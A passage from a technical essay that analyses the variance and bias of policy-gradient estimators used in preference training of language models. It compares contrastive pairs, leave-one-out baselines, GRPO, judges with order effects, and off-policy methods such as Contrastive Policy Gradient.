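Let ρ = Cov(X₁,X₂)/Var X₁ be the correlation between the two halves of the contrastive estimate. Dividing the contrastive variance by the non-contrastive variance gives

ratio = (1 + ρ)/2.

A ratio of 1 means that the second gradient doesn't reduce the variance. At ρ = 0 the ratio is ½, the same as for an average of two non-contrastive estimates from separate pairs, which would take four responses and two judgements. If the published condition holds, ρ is zero or negative, so the ratio is at most ½. Otherwise, the ratio can take any value up to 1.

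Consider first a policy with only two possible responses, whose probabilities are q and 1 − q, and a single parameter, their log-odds. Let F be the pair weight of the first response against the second, and let u = q(1 − q). The policy draws two different responses with probability 2u, u for each order. The non-contrastive estimate is then (1 − q)F in one order and qF in the other, while the contrastive estimate is F/2 in both. Identical responses have zero weight. The variances are

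non-contrastive: uF²(1 − 3u)

contrastive: uF²(½ − u)

and the ratio is (½ − u)/(1 − 3u). For the library summaries at the start of training, q = 0.9 and F = −0.25, so the variance falls from 0.0041 to 0.0023, a ratio of 0.56. The noise-to-signal ratio falls from 8.1 to 4.6.

The published condition fails in this example for every q, because the two scores always have opposite signs, which makes E[s(y)s(y')f²] = −2u²F² negative. The weaker version in the proof also fails, since the sum is still negative after adding ‖g‖² = u²F². Yet the contrastive estimate has lower variance for every q except 0.5. At q = 0.5, the scores are ½ and −½, so both orders of the pair give the same non-contrastive estimate and averaging them doesn't reduce the variance.

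In the next case, the policy has K equally likely responses, each with its own logit, and every response has an average pair weight of zero against the policy. This condition on the weights holds at the equilibrium of the penalised preference game, whatever the policy's probabilities are there. The expected gradient is then zero, so each estimate is pure noise.

With equal probabilities, every score has squared length 1 − 1/K, and the scores of two different responses have a dot product of −1/K. Hence Var X₁ = (1 − 1/K)E[f²] and Cov(X₁,X₂) = E[f²]/K, so ρ = 1/(K − 1) and

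ratio = K/(2(K − 1)).

The case K = 3 is the cycle of three responses described earlier, in which each beats one of the others with probability 2/3. With a uniform reference policy, its equilibrium is uniform, and the second gradient reduces the variance there by a quarter. The published condition fails for every K, and the ratio approaches ½ from above as K grows.

The condition does hold in a third example, with three new summaries. A and B begin with the word "The" and have probability ¼ each, while C begins with another word and has probability ½. A single parameter controls only the choice of first word and is scaled so that the scores of A and B are +1 and the score of C is −1. Suppose only the comparison between A and B has a non-zero pair weight, F.

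The non-contrastive estimate is F if A is the sampled response and B the comparison, and −F if the order is reversed. Each order has probability 1/16, so the estimate has mean zero and variance F²/8. Because s(A) − s(B) = 0, the contrastive estimate is always zero, which is the correct gradient. A comparison between two summaries that both begin with "The" carries no information about whether to begin with "The", but the non-contrastive update still changes the parameter.

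| Example | ρ | Contrastive variance ÷ non-contrastive variance | Published condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | fails |
| Two responses, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.78 | fails |
| Two responses, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.56 | fails |
| Two responses, 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.51 | fails |
| Three equally likely responses, average weights zero | 0.50 | 0.75 | fails |
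| Ten equally likely responses, average weights zero | 0.11 | 0.56 | fails |
| Shared first word | −1 | 0 | holds |

The condition often fails because scores have mean zero, which makes s(y)·s(y') average to zero over independent draws. Pairs of identical responses contribute positive dot products to that average, so the dot products for pairs of different responses must be negative on average. Only the pairs of different responses count in the published condition, because identical responses have a pair weight of zero. The condition can therefore hold only if large weights tend to go with scores that point the same way, as they do in the shared-word example.

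If a language model rarely writes the same response twice, identical pairs have little effect and the imbalance is slight. If the size of the weight is also unrelated to how well the scores align, and the gradient is small compared with its noise, ρ should be near zero and the ratio near ½. This needs to be tested on real models. Responses to one prompt share vocabulary, format and often their first few words, which could push the ratio lower. A policy that has narrowed to a few stock answers would behave more like the examples with two or three responses.

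These ratios describe the noise for a single prompt. A training batch contains many prompts, and the true gradient differs between them, which adds variance that remains however the pair is used. If this added variance is as large as the non-contrastive variance within prompts, halving the variance within prompts reduces the total by only a quarter.

The second gradient also takes computation. *A new Monte Carlo technique* defines the efficiency of a sampling method as inversely proportional to the product of its variance and the labour involved. In one of its examples, sixteen times the work cuts the variance by a factor of four million, so efficiency rises by a factor of 250,000.

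A contrastive update computes gradients for two responses instead of one. If training involved no other work, this would double the compute, and the update would break even at a variance ratio of exactly ½, the threshold that the published condition guarantees. But both updates also require generating and judging the pair, so the actual break-even ratio is between ½ and 1. It is close to 1 when responses or judgements are the scarce resource.

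### Yes-or-no labels

So far the weight has contained the exact probability p(y ≻ y'). Munos and colleagues also describe a version without a preference model, in which a person compares the two responses and the algorithm replaces p(y ≻ y') with 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, as in the pairwise REINFORCE of Tiapkin and colleagues. The variance argument still holds, because exchanging the responses turns a win into a loss, so the weight still changes sign, and the exchanged outcome is exactly as likely as the original.

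At the start of training, before the penalty has any effect, yes-or-no labels even satisfy the published condition. The weight is then always +½ or −½, so its square is always ¼ and

E[s(y)·s(y')f(y,y')²] = ¼E[s(y)]·E[s(y')] = 0.

The ratio is therefore at most ½, whatever the policy and the preferences. For the library summaries it is 0.49. The gain over the earlier 0.56 comes from pairs of identical summaries. A judge who must choose between two copies of the same text effectively tosses a coin, and a non-contrastive update follows the coin. In a contrastive update the two scores cancel. (An implementation that records identical responses as a tie loses this difference, since both estimates are then zero for such pairs.)

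Both estimates are still much noisier with yes-or-no labels than with exact probabilities. In the library example, the labels raise the non-contrastive variance from 0.0041 to 0.0220 and the contrastive variance from 0.0023 to 0.0107. Here, replacing the label with the probability reduces variance more than adding the second gradient does. Weighting the two possible outcomes of a comparison by p and 1 − p, as Calandriello and colleagues did in their experiments, is also an application of Rao-Blackwell, but it averages over the label instead of the order. The drawback is that a learned preference model can introduce its own bias, as Munos and colleagues point out.

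### The penalty term missing from Nash-MD-PG

Calandriello and colleagues say the estimates in the proof resemble the algorithms, but the match is not exact. The pair weight in the proof includes +τu(y'), the penalty on the comparison response's log-ratio, which self-play and Nash-MD-PG leave out. This term changes the variance but not the mean. Without it, the weight no longer changes sign when the responses are swapped, so neither the Cauchy-Schwarz argument nor the Rao-Blackwell argument applies.

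At the first step of training, all log-ratios are zero, so the two versions coincide and the guarantee covers both. Later, omitting the penalty on y' can raise or lower the variance. In the library summaries example with τ = 0.1, B has a probability of about 0.58 at the game's equilibrium. The preference and the penalty balance exactly there, so every pair weight is zero and the contrastive estimate has no variance. The Nash-MD-PG estimate has a variance of 0.0049 because it subtracts the penalty on y without the matching penalty on y'.

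The contrastive estimate can also be the noisier one. Suppose that readers are indifferent between two summaries, and that the policy's probability for one of them has drifted from the reference value of 0.2 to 0.6. Both algorithms should move it back toward the reference. The Nash-MD-PG estimate is nearly constant, at −0.44τ if that summary is drawn and −0.42τ if the other is. The contrastive estimate is zero when the two draws are identical, which happens 52 per cent of the time, and −0.90τ otherwise. The two estimates have the same mean, but the contrastive one has about 1,500 times the variance. Proposition D.1 does not rule this out, because it concerns the version with the extra term, which has even higher variance.

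How often either case arises depends on the size of the penalty. Calandriello and colleagues chose τ = 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG. At that value, the missing term reaches 0.4, close to the maximum of p − ½, only when a response's log-ratio reaches about 50. Long responses from a policy far from its reference could have log-ratios that large.

Implementations may also differ from the proof's setting in other ways. Munos and colleagues suggest splitting the penalty into one term per token and multiplying each token's score only by the terms from that token onwards. This lowers the noise in a way the proof does not consider. The Nash-MD-PG runs in the summarisation experiments also used a mixed opponent, so their two responses were not exchangeable.

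### Judges with order effects

The arguments so far assume that swapping the responses changes the judgement from p to 1 − p. This always holds for a Bradley-Terry reward model, which computes the preference from the difference between two rewards, but it may not hold for a preference model that takes both responses as input at once. Munos and colleagues built one from a language model, which they prompted with "Summary 1" and "Summary 2" and asked to choose the better one. They assumed that the resulting preferences were symmetric, but the prompt format does not enforce this.

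General-purpose language models often violate the assumption when they act as judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 of these models the same pairs in both orders and measured the gap between one position's share of wins and one half. On MT-Bench, a set of compared chatbot answers, the gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models mostly had smaller gaps, though GPT-5.4's was 0.083.

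Rerunning a judge does not reveal its position bias. Two of the judges gave nearly identical verdicts on repeated runs and still had a position bias above 0.1.

Averaging a judge's verdicts over both response orders can hide individual reversals. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers, measured how often a judge's preference between two responses changed when their order was swapped. The mean rate across eight judges was 31 per cent, and the lowest was 24 per cent.

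A judge's bias also varies with the task. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on summaries and found a strong preference for whichever came second. Of the 908 comparisons it classed as biased, 794 favoured the second position and one favoured the first. A developer without human labels would probably use judges like these, but the purpose-trained preference models in the earlier experiments may have smaller order effects.

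To see what an order effect does to the gradient, let J(y,y') be the probability that the judge picks y when y comes first. It splits into a preference that does not depend on order and a lean towards the first position:

J(y,y') = p(y ≻ y') + b(y,y'), where b(y,y') = ½(J(y,y') + J(y',y) − 1).

The lean b is the same for both orders of a pair, and it is negative if the judge favours the second position. In the contrastive estimate it contributes ½(s(y) − s(y'))b(y,y'), which averages to zero because exchanging the responses reverses its sign. Order effects therefore add noise to a contrastive update but no bias. In the non-contrastive estimate the lean contributes s(y)b(y,y'). This term also averages to zero if b is the same for every pair, because b then acts as a constant baseline, but it generally biases the gradient if b depends on the responses. *DIAL* (2026) cites work in which order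 sensitivity differed with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, which suggests that b varies between pairs.

On bias, then, the contrastive estimate has the advantage. On variance its guarantee is gone, as the library summaries show if the judge has a constant lean of 0.1, well within the range that Norman and colleagues measured, and always sees the sampled response first:

| Judge | Non-contrastive variance | Contrastive variance | Ratio |
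|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0.0041 | 0.0023 | 0.56 |
| Leans 0.1 towards the first position | 0.0086 | 0.0028 | 0.32 |
| Leans 0.1 towards the second position | 0.0014 | 0.0028 | 1.96 |

With a lean towards the second position, the contrastive estimate is almost twice as noisy as the non-contrastive one.

Showing the judge both orders and averaging the results fixes this, but it requires a second judgement for every pair. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) does this with ½(J(y,y') + 1 − J(y',y)) as the preference, which removes b entirely and restores the guarantee. Estimating the lean and subtracting it may require fewer judgements. *DIAL* traces Bradley-Terry models with a term for order back to 1977.

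The explanation for the last row of the table does not depend on faulty judges. A lean of 0.1 towards the second position has the same effect on the non-contrastive estimate as raising its baseline from 0.5 to 0.6, which happens to reduce variance for this policy. With an unbiased judge and a baseline of 0.7, the non-contrastive variance would be 0.0005, less than a quarter of the contrastive variance. The contrastive estimate is guaranteed to have lower variance only when the non-contrastive estimate uses the same pair weight.

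## Does a contrastive pair beat two samples with a baseline?

The comparison so far has been between the contrastive estimate and an update that needs two responses but takes a gradient from only one. A developer with two responses could instead reward each one separately, subtract a baseline from both rewards, and average the two policy gradients. Both estimators then use both responses and differ only in the baseline. In a contrastive pair, each response's baseline is the other response's reward, which is a rough estimate of the average reward.

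A gradient estimate from two samples with the exact mean reward as their baseline has lower variance than one from a contrastive pair, provided the rewards vary. On the reasoning tasks where researchers have measured the difference, the pair has about twice the variance. Without a baseline, two samples can have lower variance than the pair or much higher variance, depending on how far the rewards are from zero.

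In this comparison, every response has its own reward R. It may be a Bradley-Terry reward minus the penalty, r(y) − τu(y), or an automatic checker's score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The pair weight is now the difference between the two responses' rewards.

### A pair is a leave-one-out group of two

The leave-one-out estimator (RLOO) samples G responses to a prompt and gives each one the mean reward of the others as its baseline. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to preference training for language models. They credit it to Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, who trained a model to predict short routes through a set of cities. In symbols,

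RLOO = (1/G) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄₋ᵢ) sᵢ,

where R̄₋ᵢ is the mean of the other G − 1 rewards. This baseline does not depend on response i, so the estimate is unbiased. With two responses it becomes

½[(R₁ − R₂)s₁ + (R₂ − R₁)s₂] = ½(R₁ − R₂)(s₁ − s₂),

which is the contrastive estimate, as Tiapkin and colleagues observed.

A larger group gives an average of such pairs. The gap between Rᵢ and the mean of the other rewards is the average of the differences Rᵢ − Rⱼ, and collecting the terms for each pair gives

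RLOO = the average of ½(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)(sᵢ − sⱼ) over all G(G − 1)/2 pairs.

Suppose three responses earn rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Their leave-one-out baselines are 2, 3 and 4, so RLOO gives (3s₁ + 0s₂ − 3s₃)/3 = s₁ − s₃. The three pairs contribute s₁ − s₂, 2(s₁ − s₃) and s₂ − s₃, which also average to s₁ − s₃.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, point out that this makes RLOO a U-statistic, a kind of estimator that Hoeffding introduced in 1948. A U-statistic averages a symmetric function over every subset of a given size. The sample variance, for example, is the average of ½(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)² over all pairs. RLOO replaces one of the two reward differences in that product with a difference in scores, so it is the sample covariance between reward and score. Because scores have mean zero, the true covariance equals the policy gradient E[R s], the quantity RLOO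 should estimate.

### The variance for one prompt

Let a = R − E[R] be the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the average, and let g be the true gradient for the prompt. The average cancels from R₁ − R₂, so the pair estimate multiplies out to

½(R₁ − R₂)(s₁ − s₂) = ½(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂) − ½(a₁s₂ + a₂s₁).

The first term on the right is exactly the estimate from two samples with the mean reward as their baseline. The second term multiplies each response's reward by the other response's score. The responses are independent, so this term has mean zero and no correlation with the first. It adds only noise, with a variance of ½(Var(R)E‖s‖² + ‖g‖²). The three estimators therefore have these variances:

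- contrastive pair: ½E[a²‖s‖²] + ½Var(R)E‖s‖²
- two samples, exact mean baseline: ½(E[a²‖s‖²] − ‖g‖²)
- two samples, no baseline: ½(E[R²‖s‖²] − ‖g‖²)

A policy with two equally likely responses and one parameter, their log-odds, has scores of ½ and −½. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the true gradient is 0.25. With the exact mean reward of ½ as the baseline, the better response contributes ½ × ½ and the worse one −½ × −½, so every estimate is exactly 0.25. The contrastive pair gives 0.5 when the policy draws both responses and 0 when it draws the same one twice. Each case happens half the time, so the estimates average 0.25, but each one is off by 0.25.

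The table compares this policy with the one in the example of the two library summaries. In that example, the policy writes A with probability 0.9 and B, which has the higher reward, with probability 0.1.

| Policy and rewards | Contrastive pair | Exact mean baseline | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely responses, 1 and 0 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.03125 |
| Equally likely responses, 11 and 10 | 0.0625 | 0 | 13.8 |
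| Library summaries, 1 and 0 | 0.0369 | 0.0288 | 0.0365 |
| Library summaries, 11 and 10 | 0.0369 | 0.0288 | 5.35 |

Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the first two estimators unchanged. Without a baseline, the same change multiplies the variance by 441 for the equally likely responses and by about 147 for the library summaries.

If the length of the score is unrelated to the reward, the pair beats two samples without a baseline when

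E[R]² > Var(R) + ‖g‖²/E‖s‖².

The last term lies between zero and Var(R), so the mean reward must be more than one standard deviation from zero for the pair to have lower variance, and more than 1.41 standard deviations is always enough. With rewards of 1 and 0, the two variances are equal at a success rate between one half and two thirds. On harder problems most rewards are already zero, and subtracting another response's reward adds more noise than it removes. In the library example, the variances are nearly equal even at a success rate of 10 per cent, because the successful summary also has the longer score vector.

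The second gradient still reduces the variance. If V is the variance of the pair, the non-contrastive estimate s₁(R₁ − R₂) has a variance of 2V − ‖g‖². Adding the second gradient therefore almost halves the variance when the true gradient is small compared with its noise, but never reduces it by more than half here. The lower ratios in the earlier examples came from pair weights that were not a difference between two rewards. The pair's weakness is its baseline, which uses one reward instead of an average.

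### From pairs to groups

More responses improve the baseline, and the Hoeffding decomposition shows how quickly. It splits any U-statistic into its mean, a sum of single-sample contributions, and a remainder that depends on samples jointly. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. For RLOO, the single-sample part is the error of the estimator with the exact mean baseline, and the remainder is the average over all pairs of the earlier cross term, −½(aᵢsⱼ + aⱼsᵢ). The variance of the single-sample part falls in proportion to 1/G. The variance of the remainder falls faster, in proportion to 1/(G(G − 1)), because the cross terms of different pairs are uncorrelated.

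Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, state the result for a batch of B independently sampled prompts with G responses each. Their Lemma 1 gives the expected squared error of the gradient as

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

Writing g(x) for the gradient of prompt x, and averaging over prompts, the three constants are:

- c₁ = E‖g(x) − g‖², the variation in the true gradient from prompt to prompt, where g is now the average gradient over all prompts
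- c₂ = E‖a s − g(x)‖², the variance of a single-response estimate with the exact mean baseline
- c₃ = E[Var(R)E‖s‖² + ‖g(x)‖²], the noise from estimating the baseline with other responses, where the inner variance and expectation are for a fixed prompt

For one prompt and two responses, leaving out the variation between prompts gives (c₂ + c₃)/2. The ‖g‖² terms cancel, leaving the pair formula.

Gong and colleagues measured the constants after 150 steps of training on three synthetic reasoning tasks and two mathematics datasets. For all but DAPO-Math-17k, they used 3,200 prompts with 3,200 responses each. To save computation, they took gradients only for the last four of the models' 28 layers. The first two columns of numbers below are their measurements, and the other two follow from the lemma.

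| Task | c₃/c₂ | c₃/c₁ | Pair variance ÷ exact-baseline variance, within a prompt | Share of a pair-based gradient's error due to variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 0.93 | 6.97 | 1.93 | 12% |
| Prime factorisation | 0.91 | 40.87 | 1.91 | 2.3% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 1.01 | 28.20 | 2.01 | 3.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.92 | 290.93 | 1.92 | 0.3% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 0.93 | 507.31 | 1.93 | 0.2% |

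A contrastive pair is thus about as noisy as a single response with the exact baseline. The constants c₂ and c₃ are nearly equal, as they would be if the length of the score were unrelated to how unusual the reward is. In that case, they would differ only by twice the average of ‖g(x)‖², which is small next to the noise. Ratios slightly below 1 mean that responses with unusual rewards tend to have somewhat longer scores.

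The last column shows that, on these tasks, variation between prompts (the earlier caveat) hides little of what a better estimator gains within them. However, the rewards came from checkers, and nobody has shown that the same holds for preference rewards.

When c₃ is about equal to c₂, RLOO's variance exceeds that of the exact baseline by a fraction of about 1/(G − 1), which is 100 per cent for a pair, 33 per cent for a group of four, 14 per cent for eight and 1.6 per cent for 64. But with a fixed number of responses per batch, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts, so the largest group is not necessarily the best.

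### Large groups and the oracle

Zhou and colleagues describe the limit of this process as an oracle property. Their oracle is an algorithm that uses the true value function, the policy's expected reward on each prompt, as its baseline. They prove that RLOO's error equals the oracle's plus a term of order 1/G². As the group grows, this gap shrinks faster than either error does.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues generated 500 integer arithmetic problems of medium difficulty, such as three-step additions and single multiplications, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Three policies based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, answered the problems: the base version, the instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version with worked examples in the prompt. They estimated the squared error of the gradient with no baseline, with the leave-one-out baseline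 and with the oracle baseline, for groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64.

The estimator without a baseline had the largest error in every combination of policy and group size. RLOO was already close to the oracle with groups of 8 and nearly indistinguishable from it at 32 and 64, as the 1/(G − 1) rule predicts. The test did not include groups of two, where the rule predicts the largest gap, so it also could not show the case in which having no baseline beats a pair. When score lengths are unrelated to reward and the gradient is small, RLOO beats the estimator without a baseline once the success rate exceeds about 1/G, which is one in two for a pair and one in four for the smallest group tested.

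Zhou and colleagues also extend the oracle property from the gradient to the trained policy. That proof needs stronger conditions, including a learning rate that shrinks with every step and an expected reward with no flat regions away from its maximum.

An estimator can match the oracle without having the lowest possible variance. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among baselines that depend only on the prompt, the mean reward is best if the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward. They support this condition indirectly, by citing the success of algorithms that use the mean reward as a baseline. The condition fails in the library example, where a baseline of 0.9 did much better than the mean reward, and Han and Hu expect it to fail for language models too.

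### Rewards with an arbitrary zero

Rewards from a checker have a natural zero, but rewards from a Bradley-Terry model do not, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the model's predictions. The table of variances showed that this constant strongly affects the variance of an estimator without a baseline.

In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed the P3O algorithm around this invariance. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and they require an algorithm to make the same update under both. Any update that uses rewards only through R₁ − R₂ meets this requirement.

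The P3O derivation starts from the policy gradient with the exact mean reward as its baseline. It expresses that mean as an average over a second response, replaces the average with one sampled response, then swaps the two responses and averages the results. When the samples come from the current policy, this gives ½(R₁ − R₂)(s₁ − s₂), the two-response RLOO estimate. Replacing the average with a single sample leaves the expected gradient unchanged but introduces the cross term and its noise. P3O then adds PPO-style clipping and weights that correct for samples from a slightly older policy.

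In experiments on summarising forum posts and answering questions, P3O obtained more reward than PPO for the same divergence from the starting model. On the question-answering data, GPT-4 rated P3O's answers better than PPO's 57.0 per cent of the time. Online DPO, which is also unaffected by reward offsets, obtained slightly more reward than P3O but moved much further from the starting model, and GPT-4 rated its answers better than P3O's only 45.4 per cent of the time.

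These results favour P3O as a whole but don't isolate the effect of its pairwise estimate, because P3O differs from PPO in other ways too. It treats a response as a single action, whereas PPO updates token by token, and it clips the two responses jointly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues did not compare P3O with two separately rewarded samples and a good baseline, which is the comparison the variance formulas cover.

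### A learned baseline

PPO normally gets its baseline from a value network, a second model that learns to predict the reward. The network does not need to be very accurate to beat the baseline in a contrastive pair. Suppose its prediction for a prompt is off by e and, as before, score lengths are unrelated to rewards. For two samples, this error adds ½e²E‖s‖² to the variance of the exact-baseline estimate, whereas the pair adds ½(Var(R)E‖s‖² + ‖g‖²). The learned baseline therefore gives a lower-variance estimate whenever its error is smaller than one standard deviation of the reward on that prompt.

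With rewards of 1 and 0, even a fixed baseline of ½ meets this standard for every prompt with a success rate between about 15 and 85 per cent. Larger groups are harder to beat. A learned baseline is guaranteed to do better than a group of G samples only if its error is below the standard deviation divided by √(G − 1), or about 0.38 standard deviations for a group of eight.

Arbitrary offsets make the value network's task harder. If a reward model raises all the rewards for a prompt by 10, the network has to learn to predict 10 more for that prompt. Until it does, the offset acts as an error of e = 10. Wu, Zhu and colleagues prove that PPO, starting from the same value network, can make different updates under two equivalent reward functions. They consider this one source of PPO's instability.

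Unlike a leave-one-out baseline, a value network can also give each token its own baseline, predicted from the text before it. This can reduce the variance below what it would be with the exact mean reward as the baseline, and it adds no bias as long as the update still uses the actual reward. PPO often replaces part of the actual reward with the network's later predictions, which lowers the variance further but adds bias whenever the predictions are wrong.

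Ahmadian and colleagues tested this trade-off on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by varying λ, a PPO setting that controls how much the algorithm relies on the network's predictions. They tried values from 0, the heaviest reliance, to 1, which uses the full reward. Reward fell steadily as λ decreased, so the lower variance was not worth the added bias. They argue that variance is a smaller problem in preference training than elsewhere in reinforcement learning because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step. Lower variance could still help when it comes without bias, as it does with RLOO, which outperformed PPO on all of their datasets and models.

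The value network also takes up memory and has to be trained alongside the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues note that PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. A leave-one-out baseline doesn't need the value network.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO, now the most common group-based method for training reasoning models, differs from RLOO by including the response's own reward in the baseline and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the first difference only multiplies every RLOO weight by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. For a pair, this halves the gradient and quarters its variance, but doubling the learning rate to compensate restores the original variance of the update.

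Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, so the better response always gets a weight of +1 and the worse one −1. If the first response has the higher reward, the update is ½(s₁ − s₂), whether the gap is 0.001 or 10. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also observes that only the order of the two rewards matters. Apart from its penalty term, GRPO on pairs therefore follows the gradient of the preference game described at the start, with the higher-reward response always winning. Its update is exactly twice the contrastive estimate for that game.

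With rewards of 1 and 0, the only possible nonzero gap between two responses is 1, so GRPO on pairs is identical to RLOO. In groups of three, GRPO's division multiplies every update by √2. In groups of four or more, the factor depends on how many responses are correct, so the division changes how much weight each group gets relative to the others. In a group of eight, GRPO's update is 2.65 times RLOO's if one response is correct, but 1.75 times if four are.

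Bay and Yearick confirm that, for very large groups, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p rather than the success rate p, which gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, dividing by the standard deviation raises these prompts' share of the gradient from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. The variance formulas cannot be used to rank GRPO against RLOO in these cases, because the two methods estimate different gradients.

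*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) rewrites GRPO's objective as a sum over pairs to show that, with rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO still contrasts successes with failures under PPO-style clipping. But each pair's weight depends on the standard deviation of the whole group's rewards, so GRPO's gradient is not exactly a U-statistic. Zhou and colleagues prove that it approaches a U-statistic as the group grows.

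When all the rewards in a group are equal, subtracting the group mean makes every weight zero, and the division doesn't change that. If each reward is either 1 or 0, this happens to a pair at least half the time, and 90.5 per cent of the time at a success rate of 5 per cent. An exact baseline would still yield a gradient from such pairs. Some training systems discard these groups and sample more prompts to replace them.

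Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that this selection distorts the baseline. Among the groups that remain, the mean reward overstates the model's success rate on hard prompts and understates it on easy ones. In the extreme case of pairs, the mean is always ½. They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the distortion.

However, a distorted baseline need not distort the gradient. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing, so removing them scales up the average gradient without changing its direction, provided that the replacement prompts come from the same pool. The direction changes if the system instead resamples the same prompt until the rewards differ. For pairs, this divides each prompt's gradient by 2p(1 − p), which shifts weight towards the hardest and easiest prompts. Yang and colleagues improved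 benchmark scores with a method that gives hard prompts more weight, but the gain may come from the new weighting rather than from removing a bias.

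## What changes when the samples do not come from the current policy?

The variance comparisons so far have mostly assumed that both responses come from the current policy. But people, another model, or an earlier version of the policy may have written them. The mean score is then generally not zero, so a baseline can change the direction of the average update as well as its noise. Bias is therefore the first concern with off-policy data, because low variance is of little use if the average update leads to the wrong policy.

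Contrastive updates have an advantage here, because a constant added to both rewards still cancels within the pair, wherever the pair came from.

### When a baseline changes the gradient

Let μ(y) be the distribution that produced the data. For a softmax policy with one logit per response, the mean score is

E_μ[s(y)] = μ − π,

which is zero only if the data match the policy. Subtracting b from every reward adds −b(μ − π) to the expected gradient. A positive b pushes the policy away from the data, and a negative b pulls the policy towards them.

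Suppose a dataset contains the two library summaries in equal numbers, while the policy still writes A with probability 0.9. The mean score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.4. With rewards of 1 for B and 0 for A, the expected non-contrastive gradient is −0.45 + 0.4b, where b is the baseline. This is −0.45 with no baseline, −0.25 with b = 0.5, and +0.35 with b = 2. In the last case, training makes the worse summary more likely. On-policy, all three choices give the same mean gradient, −0.09. The contrastive estimate averages −0.25 on this dataset, and adding the same constant to both rewards does not change it.

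Off-policy, the contrastive and non-contrastive updates still have the same mean if y and y' are independent draws from the same μ and both updates use the full pair weight f. A pair is then equally likely to occur in either order, so the earlier exchange argument still applies, and the contrastive estimate still has the lower variance. The means differ when the non-contrastive update uses a fixed baseline or omits the penalty on the comparison response, as Nash-MD-PG does, although both choices are unbiased on-policy.

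### Importance sampling

The classical correction multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability in the data:

∇J = E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y))(R(y) − b)s(y)].

Weighting each sample by the ratio π/μ turns an average over μ into an average over π, so the mean score is zero again and any constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the library dataset, the ratios are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the expected gradient returns to −0.09.

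The estimate becomes noisy when the current policy often produces responses that are rare in the data, because a few samples get very large weights. Long responses make this worse, since the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token and the tokens are independent, the squared ratio for a 500-token response averages about 145. As a rough guide, the estimate is then about as precise as one from 1/145 as many fresh samples. PPO limits the problem by clipping the ratios, but it still needs data from a recent version of the policy.

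Importance sampling also requires the probability μ(y), which is unknown when people wrote the responses, as Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues point out in *Contrastive Policy Gradient* (2024).

### Contrastive Policy Gradient

Flet-Berliac and colleagues proposed an algorithm, CoPG, that needs neither ratios nor fresh samples. It takes two responses to the same prompt, with a reward for each. Write R_τ(y) = R(y) − τu(y) for the reward after the penalty, where u(y) is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference. CoPG maximises the average of

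ℓ(y,y') = (R_{τ/2}(y) − R_{τ/2}(y'))(u(y) − u(y'))

over pairs in which y comes from a distribution μ₁ and y' independently from μ₂. The two distributions can be the same, and the algorithm never needs their probabilities.

The reason for the half-strength penalty is clearer in terms of the reward gap D = R(y) − R(y') and the margin m = u(y) − u(y'). The loss is then Dm − τm²/2, and differentiating the square restores the full penalty:

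∇ℓ = (D − τm)∇m = (R_τ(y) − R_τ(y'))(s(y) − s(y')).

On fresh samples this is twice the two-response RLOO estimate. Completing the square gives

ℓ = D²/(2τ) − (D − τm)²/(2τ).

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising ℓ is a least-squares fit of τ times the margin to the reward gap. If we replace the reward gap with ½ in favour of the preferred response, the squared term becomes the IPO loss, up to scale.

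The main theorem states that, if μ₁, μ₂ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses, the only policy that maximises the average of ℓ is π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)exp(R(y)/τ). This is also the solution of the penalised reward problem. The proof has three steps:

1. At π*, τu(y) equals R(y) minus a constant. The constant cancels between two responses, so τm = D and every squared term is zero.
2. Any other maximiser must also make the squared term zero for every pair that can occur. R(y) − τu(y) must therefore be the same for all responses.
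3. The probabilities sum to one, which leaves only one possible value for that constant. The maximiser is π*.

If the policy class contains π*, the theorem holds regardless of how often each pair occurs, because π* satisfies all the pairs at once. A model that cannot represent π* has to trade off how well it fits different pairs, so the data distribution affects the result.

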